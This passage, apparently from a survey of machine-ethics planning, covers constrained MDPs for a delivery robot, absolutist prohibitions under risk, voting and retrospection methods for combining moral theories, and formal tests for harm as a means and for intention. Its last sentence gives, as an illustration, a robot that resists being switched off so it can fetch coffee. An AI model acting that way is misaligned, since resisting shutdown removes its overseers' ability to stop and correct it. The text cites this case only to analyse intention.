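The conditions on $\mu$ do not quite match the moral principles they represent. The duty condition discounts later penalties, unlike the duty principle. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty incurred ten steps into a run is multiplied by $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. A car with a tolerance of 1 could therefore incur an expected penalty of 2.8 at that point and still pass. Discounting makes little difference if the violations come early, as they do in the illustrated journey, but on a long delivery the undiscounted total could be well over the tolerance.

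There is no obvious ethical reason to care less about a pedestrian near the end of the route. Dropping discounting, at least from the penalties, solves this problem. Svegliato and colleagues allow for other decision models, including the *stochastic shortest path problem*, in which runs end at a goal and the total can stay finite without a discount. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions under which optimal policies exist for undiscounted totals.

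The looser treatment of states that the policy never reaches is unavoidable in this program. Two policies that differ only in such states have identical occupancy measures, so they satisfy the same conditions on $\mu$. Svegliato and colleagues' theorem that any moral principle can become a condition on occupancies therefore needs an exception for principles that govern actions in unreached states. This matters when the model is wrong, for example if roadworks push the courier into a street that it had no chance of entering in the model. The program has not checked the courier's actions there. An engineer can fix this by giving every state a small probability of being the starting point. The flow constraint then makes every state's occupancy positive, so the forbidden-state and exemplar conditions apply everywhere. The duty condition would need more care, because the change would also alter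 the average that it limits.

The exemplar condition has a different flaw. As printed, it correctly sets the occupancy of an unapproved action to zero, but it also caps the occupancy of an approved action at 1. Occupancies can exceed 1 in states that a policy revisits. In the driving domain, the car stays at the office once it arrives, repeating the same action indefinitely. Each road takes three steps (a turn, a change of speed and a cruise), so a three-road journey takes nine. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the office then has an occupancy of $10 \times 0.9^9$, or about 3.9, and the car would fail the test even if every exemplar had stayed there too. The cap evidently did no harm in the published simulations, since the car lost no more value with the cautious exemplars than with the forbidden states. A safer version replaces the cap of 1 with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no occupancy can exceed.

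### When no policy passes

If a system is unrealizable, no set of occupancies satisfies all the conditions, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible. For a numerical limit, the engineer can find out how much too strict it is by solving a second linear program, which ignores the task and minimises expected violations. For the courier, the minimum is 0, achieved by taking route C. If the town closed route C, the minimum would rise to 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 would be too strict by 0.05.

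Exemplar and forbidden-state tests have no such adjustable setting. Suppose the exemplar only drove a certain road in light traffic. A car that turns onto that road has a 0.2 chance of meeting heavy traffic, for which it has no approved speed, so it must avoid the road. If every road out of its starting point has a gap of this kind, no policy passes the test. More examples would help. With a forbidden-state test, more information can make the problem worse, because a more careful model of the world will include small risks that a cruder one left out. Suppose route C has a one-in-a-million chance of a forbidden near miss, and even in the depot there is some chance of a visitor standing too close. The test then forbids every route, as well as staying in the depot.

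### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have the same problem with absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked how such a theory should treat an act that only *might* be of a forbidden kind. Huemer (2010) sets out three possible answers in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. The first forbids an act if there is any chance that it is wrong, which rules out nearly everything. For example, a court that may never punish an innocent person could not convict anyone, because any defendant might be innocent. The second forbids an act only if it is certain to be wrong, so the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third forbids an act if the probability that it is wrong is above some threshold $t$.

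Jackson and Smith object to thresholds with an example of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and the skiers may not know what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each skier has an independent 0.08 chance of being innocent. Shooting each skier is permissible when judged separately, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.92^2$, or about 0.15.

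Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, so the risks to the two skiers should not be added together. A planner could follow this view by giving each affected person or group a separate limit. The linear program would allow this, although each extra limit can require one more randomised choice. The courier's single limit instead combines the risks to everyone the courier might pass.

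Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), gives a reason for having a threshold at all. He imagines someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If no promise was made, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the probability of a promise is 0.5 or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so choosing the game would be irrational. At 0.49 the argument fails, because the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance. A threshold near one half would be unacceptable for a robot that might run someone over, and Tarsney concedes that it is implausibly lax for grave wrongs such as punishing the innocent. He presents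 it as a minimum that stricter principles could raise.

Tarsney argues that a constraint applies to each choice separately, so two permissible shots at the skiers remain permissible together. He admits that this has an awkward consequence. If one bullet would kill both skiers, firing it is permissible only if the shooter could also have shot them one at a time. A planner that judged each choice separately would ignore any risk below $t$, even as such risks added up. For example, a courier that runs a 0.001 risk on each of 500 streets has about a 39% chance of at least one violation.

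*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) applies the threshold idea to machines by rounding. The agent calculates the expected severity of each act's duty violations, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, picks the acts with the lowest result and breaks ties by expected value. Rounded to the nearest 0.25, route A's 0.5 violations stay at 0.5 while route B's 0.1 becomes 0, so B ties with C and wins on task value. Because the rule rounds expected severity rather than probability alone, it still treats a small risk of killing a billion people as far worse than the same risk of killing one. It also returns an answer when every option is bad, whereas a constrained planner returns nothing. But someone could split one certain killing into many acts, each with a probability of killing so small that it rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent's past risks accumulate.

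Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, also lets agents ignore sufficiently small risks, but proposes to measure a risk's size by how *abnormal* the bad outcome would be instead of how probable. An MDP specifies probabilities but not abnormality, so an engineer would have to add that information by hand. Smith also explains why an infinite penalty cannot replace a prohibition. Suppose three drugs cure a disease but cause a fatal reaction with probability 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, and a doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. A courier with an infinite penalty for violations would likewise be indifferent between routes A and B.

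Barrington's repair amounts to a risk budget, which Tarsney thinks is implausible for people. If someone may take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so once, even though at least one innocent person would almost certainly die (with probability about 0.99996). Tarsney argues that it would be strange if one person could not take the same thousand risks over a lifetime merely because the earlier ones had used up a "moral risk budget".

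The objection is weaker for a delivery fleet, because a single operator is accountable for every run and the planner decides them all in advance. The duty tolerance $\tau$ is already a budget of this kind. It limits the total risk within a run, however finely the robot divides that risk, but it resets with each run, so the engineer has to decide what period the budget covers. If the budget is 0.1 expected violations per delivery, the courier takes route B every time and can expect 100 violations in a thousand deliveries. If the same 0.1 covers all thousand deliveries, the courier can take route B only once.

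## Planning when moral theories disagree

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that when stakeholders disagree, a policy should have to pass the tests of several moral theories at once. But there may be no policy that passes them all, even when each test is easy to pass on its own. Suppose the courier's parcel contains medicine that a patient needs by noon, and only route A is fast enough.

| Route | Expected violations | Chance of arriving late |
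|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A theory about pedestrians allows an average of at most 0.1 violations per delivery, and a theory about patients allows at most one late delivery in ten. Routes B and C meet only the first limit, and route A meets only the second. Mixing the routes can't meet both limits, because the robot must take route A for at least 90% of deliveries to be on time nine times in ten, and that causes an average of at least 0.45 violations per delivery.

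The joint test requires no common scale, because each theory's limit is in its own units. But when no policy passes, the parcel stays in the depot, which is also wrong under the patient theory.

### Whose interests count

The two courier theories disagree partly because each considers different people. Nashed and colleagues make this choice explicit by defining a *moral community*, the set of agents whose welfare counts in a decision. A developer can give the planner a model of each member, consisting of the states the member can be in and how good each state is for them. A system is *inclusive* if it models every member, *selective* if it models some, and *exclusive* if it models none. The encodings based on forbidden states, duties and exemplars are all exclusive.

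They also classify systems by what the models contain. A *state-aware* system represents the members' situations, a *value-aware* one also represents their welfare, and a *transition-aware* one represents how its own actions change their situations. The developer decides who belongs to the community, so an "inclusive" system can still leave people out. In their lane-merging example, the community contains only other motorists, so a car that models all of them is inclusive even if it ignores cyclists.

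These models allow three more theories, each with a tolerance $\tau$. In the table, $V_i$ is member $i$'s value function, $\hat V_i(s)$ is that member's expected value when the system is in state $s$, and $\check V_i^{a}(s)$ is their expected value after the system takes action $a$.

| Theory | Test on the policy |
|---|---|
| Veil of ignorance | $\lvert V^\pi(s) - V_i(s_i)\rvert \le \tau$ whenever $s$ and $s_i$ differ only in hidden features |
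| Golden Rule | $\hat V_i(s) - \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \le \tau$ for every state and member |
| Act utilitarianism | $\sum_i \check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)$ is within $\tau$ of the highest total that any action achieves |

The veil of ignorance comes from John Rawls, who proposed judging arrangements without knowing one's own position in them. Its encoding requires similar prospects for two drivers who differ only in a hidden feature, such as their lane. The Golden Rule encoding limits only how much any one member can lose at each step, so small losses can still add up over a journey.

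Act utilitarianism always permits at least one policy, because the action with the highest total utility passes its test, but the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance may permit none. Those two also require different amounts of computation. For 100 states, two actions and four members with 100 states each, the published bounds are about 2.4 billion operations to build the Golden Rule's constraints and 120,000 for a veil over one feature. In practice, most transitions have probability zero, and Nashed and colleagues generated policies for problems of about this size in under a second.

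One test of the theories used a car with right of way where two lanes merge. At each step the car can let another car in or continue, and without a moral test it always continues. Under utilitarianism, it always let others in at tolerances below 1.8, let them in only in some states between 1.8 and 3.8, and always continued above 3.8. Under the Golden Rule, it let others in only in some states, and only at tolerances below 0.48. With the lane hidden, no policy satisfied the veil of ignorance at tolerances below 1.69, and above that the car could always continue. Leaving aside policies that randomise, the veil therefore either prevented the car from operating or had no effect on its behaviour. The encoding treats other drivers' values as fixed, so letting someone in does not count as helping them.

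The utilitarian result depended on knowing how the car's actions affect others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced that information with uniform guesses, the car always continued, even at zero tolerance.

If members' values use different scales, the suggested fix is to normalise each member's values and make the tolerance proportional. This is fairly harmless for the Golden Rule, which considers each member separately. In a utilitarian sum, however, the normalisation determines how much one person's loss counts against another's. If everyone's values run from 0 to 1, a pedestrian's death and a motorist's longest delay might both count as a loss of 1. The developer also still has to choose one of the three theories or require several at once.

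### Judging policies by hypothetical retrospection

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, combine several moral theories in one planning problem and return the least objectionable policy when no policy satisfies them all. Their *Multi-Moral Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* is an MDP with goal states, a fixed number of steps, a cost for every step and a budget for the expected total cost. It also includes a set of ranked moral theories. Higher-ranked theories take priority, and theories can share a rank.

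Each moral theory uses its own kind of information. Utilitarianism uses a number, which the planner adds up over time and averages over possible outcomes. An absolute ban on stealing uses a yes-or-no value, and a policy violates the ban if it has any chance of leading to a theft. For each theory, the developer specifies how to read the information from each transition, how to combine it across possible outcomes, and which results are better.

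To compare policies, Kolker and colleagues adapt *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. The idea is to imagine looking back on a decision from each way it could turn out, and to ask whether it was right given what one knew at the time. The program represents every possible outcome of every policy as an argument for that policy. An outcome of policy X *attacks* an outcome of policy Y if, according to some theory, two things are true:

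- The outcome of X is better than the outcome of Y.
- X was better than Y in expectation.

The second condition prevents the program from treating bad luck as a bad decision. If a company funds research with a 50% chance of saving lives instead of making a beauty product, and the research fails, the failure does not count against the choice. The program also cancels an attack if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy under attack.

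A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it leads to an outcome under attack, summed over the theories. The planner picks the policy with the lowest total.

In the running example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it. In a small version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin at once, the probabilities are 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death counts as −10.

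- Waiting leads to Hal's death with probability 0.84, for an expected utility of −8.4. Stealing has an expected utility of −5, so under utilitarianism every outcome in which Hal waits and dies is under attack. The non-acceptability of waiting is 0.84.
- Under the ban, every outcome of stealing is under attack, whoever survives. The non-acceptability of stealing is 1.

If the two theories share a rank, Hal should therefore wait.

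This procedure needs no exchange rate between thefts and deaths because it compares outcomes only on each theory's own scale. Counting a death as −1,000 would therefore leave both totals unchanged, but this also means that the procedure does not account for how much is at stake. In the courier example, suppose a delivery involves at most one violation and the two theories share a rank. Route A has a non-acceptability of 0.5, route C has 1 because it is always late, and route B has 1.1, so the robot takes route A. If the pedestrian theory has a higher rank, the robot takes route C. Both choices stay the same whether a late parcel means mild discomfort or death.

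The totals also depend on how the developer counts theories. If the developer included two versions of utilitarianism that agree about Hal, the non-acceptability of waiting would double to 1.68, and Hal should then steal. The printed formula also counts every attacking argument rather than every theory. Waiting has three possible outcomes in the example, and each attacks every outcome of stealing, so the formula gives stealing a non-acceptability of 3 instead of the published 1. Under this formula, describing one policy's outcomes in finer detail could worsen the scores of the other policies.

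### The search and the larger insulin problem

Comparing every policy in this way would take too long, so the planner first narrows the field:

1. It starts from the initial state, with rough estimates of what each theory could achieve from states it has not yet explored.
2. For each action in an explored state, it combines the estimates for the possible next states into a list of values, one for each theory and one for cost.
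3. It discards lists that exceed the budget and lists that are *Pareto dominated*, meaning that another list is at least as good on every entry and better on one.
4. It adds the states that the remaining actions can reach, and repeats until there are none to add and the values settle.
5. It extracts the surviving policies, lists their outcomes and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, breaking ties by cost.

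The policies can depend on the time as well as the state. Otherwise, an investment system that does good by giving to charity would have to either never give or give at every opportunity until it went bankrupt. With a time-dependent policy, it can give for a while and then pursue its goal.

In the larger insulin problem, the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten-minute step without insulin. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for her. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another considers only Carla's. When the two theories ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. It also chose to steal when Hal's theory ranked first, but it chose to wait when Carla's did. Adding the ban on stealing at the same rank raised non-acceptability to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal.

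The ban contributed much less here than in the small version, where it contributed 1, probably because Hal usually dies before he can complete the theft, so few outcomes violate the ban. The attempt became more acceptable because it was likely to fail, which is a questionable reason to permit it.

Kolker and colleagues report that non-acceptability fell to 0.147 when they replaced the ban with a theory that permits stealing with compensation. But they also ranked Carla's theory below Hal's in that run, so compensation alone may not explain the fall.

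Each run took less than 60 milliseconds, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still explored 243 of them. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Weighting the norms

A more direct approach weights each norm by its importance. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write norms in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time, such as "the robot always keeps clear of pedestrians". They combine these norms with an MDP so that the agent can handle conflicts when outcomes are uncertain. They demonstrate this in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) defines a norm system as a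 list of such statements, each with a non-negative weight.

If the courier minimises the weighted total of its violations and late deliveries, it always has a best policy. But the weights, like the penalties in a blended reward, determine how many late deliveries it will accept to avoid one violation. If a late delivery has weight 1, the courier takes route A when a violation's weight is below 2 and route C when it is above 2.

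An engineer who believes that pedestrians come first might therefore choose a weight of 2.1. On a quieter day, when route A averages 0.4 violations, its weighted total is 0.84, and the robot takes it. The weights alone do not guarantee that the more important norm takes precedence. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, make this objection to their earlier method, in which engineers set penalties by trial and error. They now calculate penalties from a priority order. The objection applies to any hand-picked weights, though an engineer would want a fixed exchange rate if neither norm has absolute priority.

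### Letting theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider a designer who is unsure which moral theory is correct and gives each a *credence*, or degree of belief. The obvious rule, multiplying each theory's scores by its credence and adding the results, makes the robot's choice depend on the scale of those scores. Suppose the courier's designer has equal credence in both theories, and each violation or late delivery scores −1. Route A then totals −0.25 and route C −0.5, so the robot takes A. If the pedestrian theory scores each violation as −10 instead, route A totals −2.5 and the robot takes C. Both versions of the pedestrian theory rank the risks identically, and neither theory determines which scale is right.

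Ecoffet and Lehman want a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale. In *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory, and every learner has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The program multiplies the votes by credence and chooses the action with the highest total. Changing a theory's scale makes no difference because the budget stays the same.

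They tested this on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save people from a runaway trolley by harming someone else. In a single dilemma, both learners used their entire budgets, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were in danger. The method also ignored compromises. When the options were to push a man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing, it never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley.

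*Variance voting* avoids both problems by calculating votes from the theories' actual preferences. In any given state, theory $i$ casts this vote on action $a$:

$$v_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $Q_i(a)$ is theory $i$'s expected total score after action $a$. The formula subtracts $\mu_i$, the average over the available actions, and divides by $\sigma_i$, the spread of the theory's scores averaged over the states the agent visits. As in Nash voting, the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies $\sigma_i$ by 10, so the vote is unchanged. Because $\sigma_i$ is an average over states, a theory still has more influence in a state where more than usual is at stake.

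The courier makes only one choice, so its votes are easy to calculate:

| Route | Pedestrian theory | Patient theory | Total at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.39 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.46 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.93 | −0.71 | 0.11 |

The robot takes route C, whereas hypothetical retrospection with equal ranks selected route A. The choices differ because the two methods use different rules to avoid needing an exchange rate between violations and late parcels.

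A different weakness of variance voting is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. If the credence in the pedestrian theory is 0.49, the robot takes route C when route B is open and route A when B is closed, although B never wins. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they gave the trolley agent a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected. Utilitarianism rejected it more strongly, which increased the spread of utilitarianism's scores and weakened its vote on everything else. Ecoffet and Lehman relate this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which a deterministic voting rule must let a single theory dictate the result if it ignores irrelevant options and never picks an option that every theory considers worse than another.

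Sequences of decisions add another difficulty. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Standard Q-learning assumes that each theory will control the next action, so the utilitarian vote for lying was too strong. The agent often lied and then did not push, which saved nobody and was worse under deontology than doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training each theory on the action the joint policy would take next.

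Even then, a stable policy may not exist. They constructed a problem in which choosing either action changes the spreads in favour of the other, so a learner that cannot randomise switches back and forth forever. They suggest that a 50–50 mixture would be stable, but Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

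## Checking whether a plan uses harm as a means

In the *switch* version of the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people by pulling a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the *footbridge* version, the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both versions, acting kills one man and saves five people, so a planner that only counts deaths treats them the same. Most people accept pulling the lever, but many think it is wrong to push the man.

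According to the *doctrine of double effect*, the difference lies in what the death contributes. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley. On the side track, the man's presence contributes nothing, and the five would survive even if the track were empty. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, state the doctrine as five conditions:

1. The action itself is morally good or neutral.
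2. The agent intends some good consequence.
3. The agent intends no bad consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to the goal.
5. The good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

The fourth condition on its own is the *do-no-instrumental-harm* principle. The stricter *do-no-harm* principle forbids causing any harm, even as a side effect, but allows the agent to stand by while harm happens. Lindner and colleagues also define an "Asimovian" principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids standing by.

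Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give a practical reason to build the doctrine into machines. In experiments by Hauser and colleagues, people's choices in a series of dilemmas followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical views. This makes it a useful guide to which plans people will accept, though the experiments don't show that those people are right.

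### Deleting the harm from the plan

Lindner and colleagues use classical planning, in which every action has a definite result and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as "the five are alive". Actions have preconditions and effects, and outside events happen at set times whatever the agent does. The modeller gives each action and each fact a utility. A fact with negative utility is a harm.

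| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting facts | the man and the five are alive, the lever points right | the man is on the bridge, the five are alive |
| Agent's action | *pull*: the lever points left | *push*: the man is dead on the track |
| Outside events | the trolley takes the track that the lever selects, then kills whoever is on it | the trolley kills the five if the man is still on the bridge |
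| Goal | the five are alive | the five are alive |
| Utility of the action | 0 | −1 |
| Utility of the final state | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the harmful effect from the plan's actions, runs the plan again and checks whether the goal still holds. During this second run, it skips any action whose preconditions are no longer true.

- In the switch case, take away the man's death. The lever still points left, the trolley still leaves the main track and the five survive, so the death is a side effect.
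- In the footbridge case, take away the effect "dead on the track". The man stays on the bridge, the trolley reaches the five and the goal fails, so the death is a means.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions of the doctrine. Pushing the man fails the fourth condition. It also fails the first, because the model gives pushing a utility of −1. A modeller who considered pushing neutral could remove the failure of the first condition but not the failure of the fourth. Such failures can also serve as explanations. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extracts the reasons why a plan breaks a principle, for example that the plan involves lying and lying is bad.

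If several actions have the same effect, the program has to try deleting that effect from every subset of those actions. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the illumination from just one action leaves the other source of light, so the program must delete it from both to show that the goal depends on it. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, however, the program must delete the effect of exactly one press to change the outcome, because deleting both leaves the light as it was.

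However, the definition considers only one harmful fact at a time. A plan might push two men off the footbridge, each heavy enough to stop the trolley alone. If one man's death is deleted, the other man still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. If pushing itself is neutral, the doctrine would then forbid pushing one man but permit pushing two. Deleting several harms together would solve this.

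The check also deletes harmful effects only from the agent's own actions, so harm caused by an outside event can never count as a means. The footbridge model avoids this problem by making death an immediate effect of the push. In a more realistic model, the push would put the man on the track alive, and the trolley would then kill him. The plan would pass the check because the push would have no harmful effect to delete.

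Another limitation is that only harms in the final state count. If the courier robot passes too close to a pedestrian, that event ends before the final state, so the model would need a permanent fact such as "the robot has passed too close to someone" to count it.

### How hard the checks are

The do-no-harm test removes whole actions from a plan instead of deleting effects. A plan passes only if every harm in its final state would remain no matter which of its actions the agent left out. Pulling and pushing both fail, while doing nothing passes because there is no action to leave out.

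| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology (no bad actions) | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
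| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |

A *polynomial-time* check stays manageable as plans grow. For a *co-NP-complete* problem, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although a counterexample, once found, quickly shows that a plan fails. *PSPACE-complete* problems, which include planning itself, are at least as hard, and researchers believe they are harder.

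Checking whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism takes a lot of computation because it requires determining whether any other plan could do better. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two rewards of equal value. The agent can collect one immediately, but can collect the other only after solving the problem. Collecting just the easy reward is permissible only if the problem has no solution, so a program that could check permissibility could also solve any planning problem.

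The proof for do-no-harm encodes a logical formula in a plan. Each of several actions makes one variable true, and skipping that action leaves the variable false. The agent can avoid the harm only if some combination of skipped actions satisfies the formula, and finding such a combination is known to be computationally hard.

These are worst cases. For a 20-step plan, a do-no-harm check may have to test skipping about a million subsets of actions. But the instrumental-harm check only has to consider actions that produce the same harmful fact. If each harm occurs once, one rerun per harm is enough, whatever the length of the plan. The check becomes slow only when many actions repeat the same harm.

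*Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner et al., 2020; listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*), the journal version, addresses the same two problems of judging whole plans and computing those judgements. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) addresses the broader question of which moral machines are possible given what computers can do.

### Adding the agent's intentions

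In Lindner and colleagues' tests, the only evidence of what the agent intends is the goal in the planning problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention separately. Their *deontic cognitive event calculus* is a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, and for what it ought to do. An action complies with the doctrine, up to a chosen time horizon, if a theorem prover can establish that:

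- the action is not forbidden;
- its net utility is above some positive threshold;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect;
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

A further proposed condition is that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. The formal version omits this condition because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations.

One program tests whether a plan uses harm as a means by removing every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, then checking whether the good effect still follows. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever still saves the others when the man on the side track is removed, so the harm to him is not a means. The good effect no longer follows when the man on the bridge is removed, because saving the others depends on pushing him.

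This test is unreliable when the harm and the benefit involve the same person, a weakness they acknowledge for shared objects in general. Suppose a drug gives a patient a rash and then cures her. If the program removes the patient, there is nobody to cure, so the rash counts as a means to the cure. Lindner and colleagues' test would delete only the rash. The cure would still happen, so the rash would not count as a means.

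Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both trolley cases, with two people in danger instead of five. The agent believed that it ought to save them, and the logic derived from this that it intended to. The switch passed every condition, while the push failed only the one about means. Checking that condition took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. The logic can represent intentions, but only the causal test distinguished the two cases.

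Another example shows why the intention conditions matter. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord judge that only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect, even though both have the same utility function and available actions. They conclude that a verifier needs direct access to a system's intentions, and that nobody can verify a complete black box.

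It is hard to see how a car that likes killing dogs could have the same utility function as one that doesn't, unless the function measures how good outcomes are rather than what each car is trying to achieve. The other argument against deriving intentions from utilities is that most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they think it is out of reach. That is a good argument against using utilities alone, but we might still be able to derive intentions from utilities together with beliefs about cause and effect.

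For an ordinary planner, they sketch a simpler test, which counts a harm as a means to a later effect if the harm is a precondition of some action that comes before the action producing that effect. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions in a plan can serve different parts of the goal. If a robot has two unrelated errands, a harm that helps only with the first would count as a means to the second.

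### Why a violation limit misses the difference

Suppose the courier's route A has two versions with the same task value and the same average number of violations. In one, the pavement is narrow and the robot brushes past people, so the near misses are a side effect. In the other, the pavement is crowded and the robot drives at people to make them jump aside, so the near misses are a means of clearing its path. A violation limit treats the two versions alike, because a constraint on occupancies measures how often the robot commits a violation, but not what would have happened without the violation.

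An engineer could supply this information with a second MDP, in which the near misses don't happen and so people stay where they are. Under the same policy, the robot would still deliver on time along the narrow pavement but would get stuck on the crowded one. However, the policy's occupancies in the second MDP are not, in general, weighted sums of its occupancies in the original, so the engineer cannot simply add the test to the linear program as another condition.

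The test could still serve as a moral principle in Svegliato and colleagues' sense, but the engineer could no longer use a linear program to quickly find the best policy that passes it. If "drive at a pedestrian" is a separate action in the model, the engineer can forbid it and keep the linear program. Forbidding single actions doesn't help when an action uses people as a means only in combination with later steps.

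An MDP also has a reward to maximise instead of a goal, and it may not divide its states into separate facts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing each state by several variables, attaching utilities to their values, and adding goal states. Chance would still be a problem, because neither Lindner and colleagues' planning model nor Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic handles probabilities. If scaring pedestrians raised the probability of arriving on time from 0.90 to 0.95, the deletion test would need a rule for deciding whether arriving on time "depends" on scaring them.

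### Defining intention by cause and preference

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, derive intentions from an agent's utilities and its beliefs about what causes what. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. More precisely, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect some variables if they belong to a set $O$ for which

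$$EU(a) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \text{, with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it})$$

and no smaller part of $O$ satisfies the same condition. $EU$ is expected utility and $REF(a)$ is a set of alternative actions. If the agent could have those outcomes anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as $a$. Among the outcomes that $a$ might produce, the agent intends the one with the highest expected utility, so a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended the cure and not the death.

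The condition uses a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons to act. In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if it made no difference to whether one of them died, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Holding both outcomes fixed, so that the bomb changes neither, removes his reason to plant it.

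Lindner and colleagues delete the harm and check whether the plan fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead take the harm as given and check whether the agent still has a reason to act. Their test identifies the plan to push two men off the footbridge as using harm as a means, because if either man were already dead on the track, the trolley would stop and the agent could do at least as well by doing nothing.

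The result depends on the alternatives in $REF(a)$. Suppose an agent can save George, for a utility of 9, or save Tom and Jim but ruin its new shoes, for a utility of 8.5. It saves George. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, the agent intended to save George but didn't intend to protect its shoes. If the set includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent intended both to save George and to protect its shoes. An engineer who leaves the morally better option out of the set could therefore miss a selfish motive.

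Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is even harder in the worst case than the co-NP-complete checks above. But if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, the computation is manageable.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but object that it lets an agent intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the money. He would still burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy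 it. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to prevent the shutdown.

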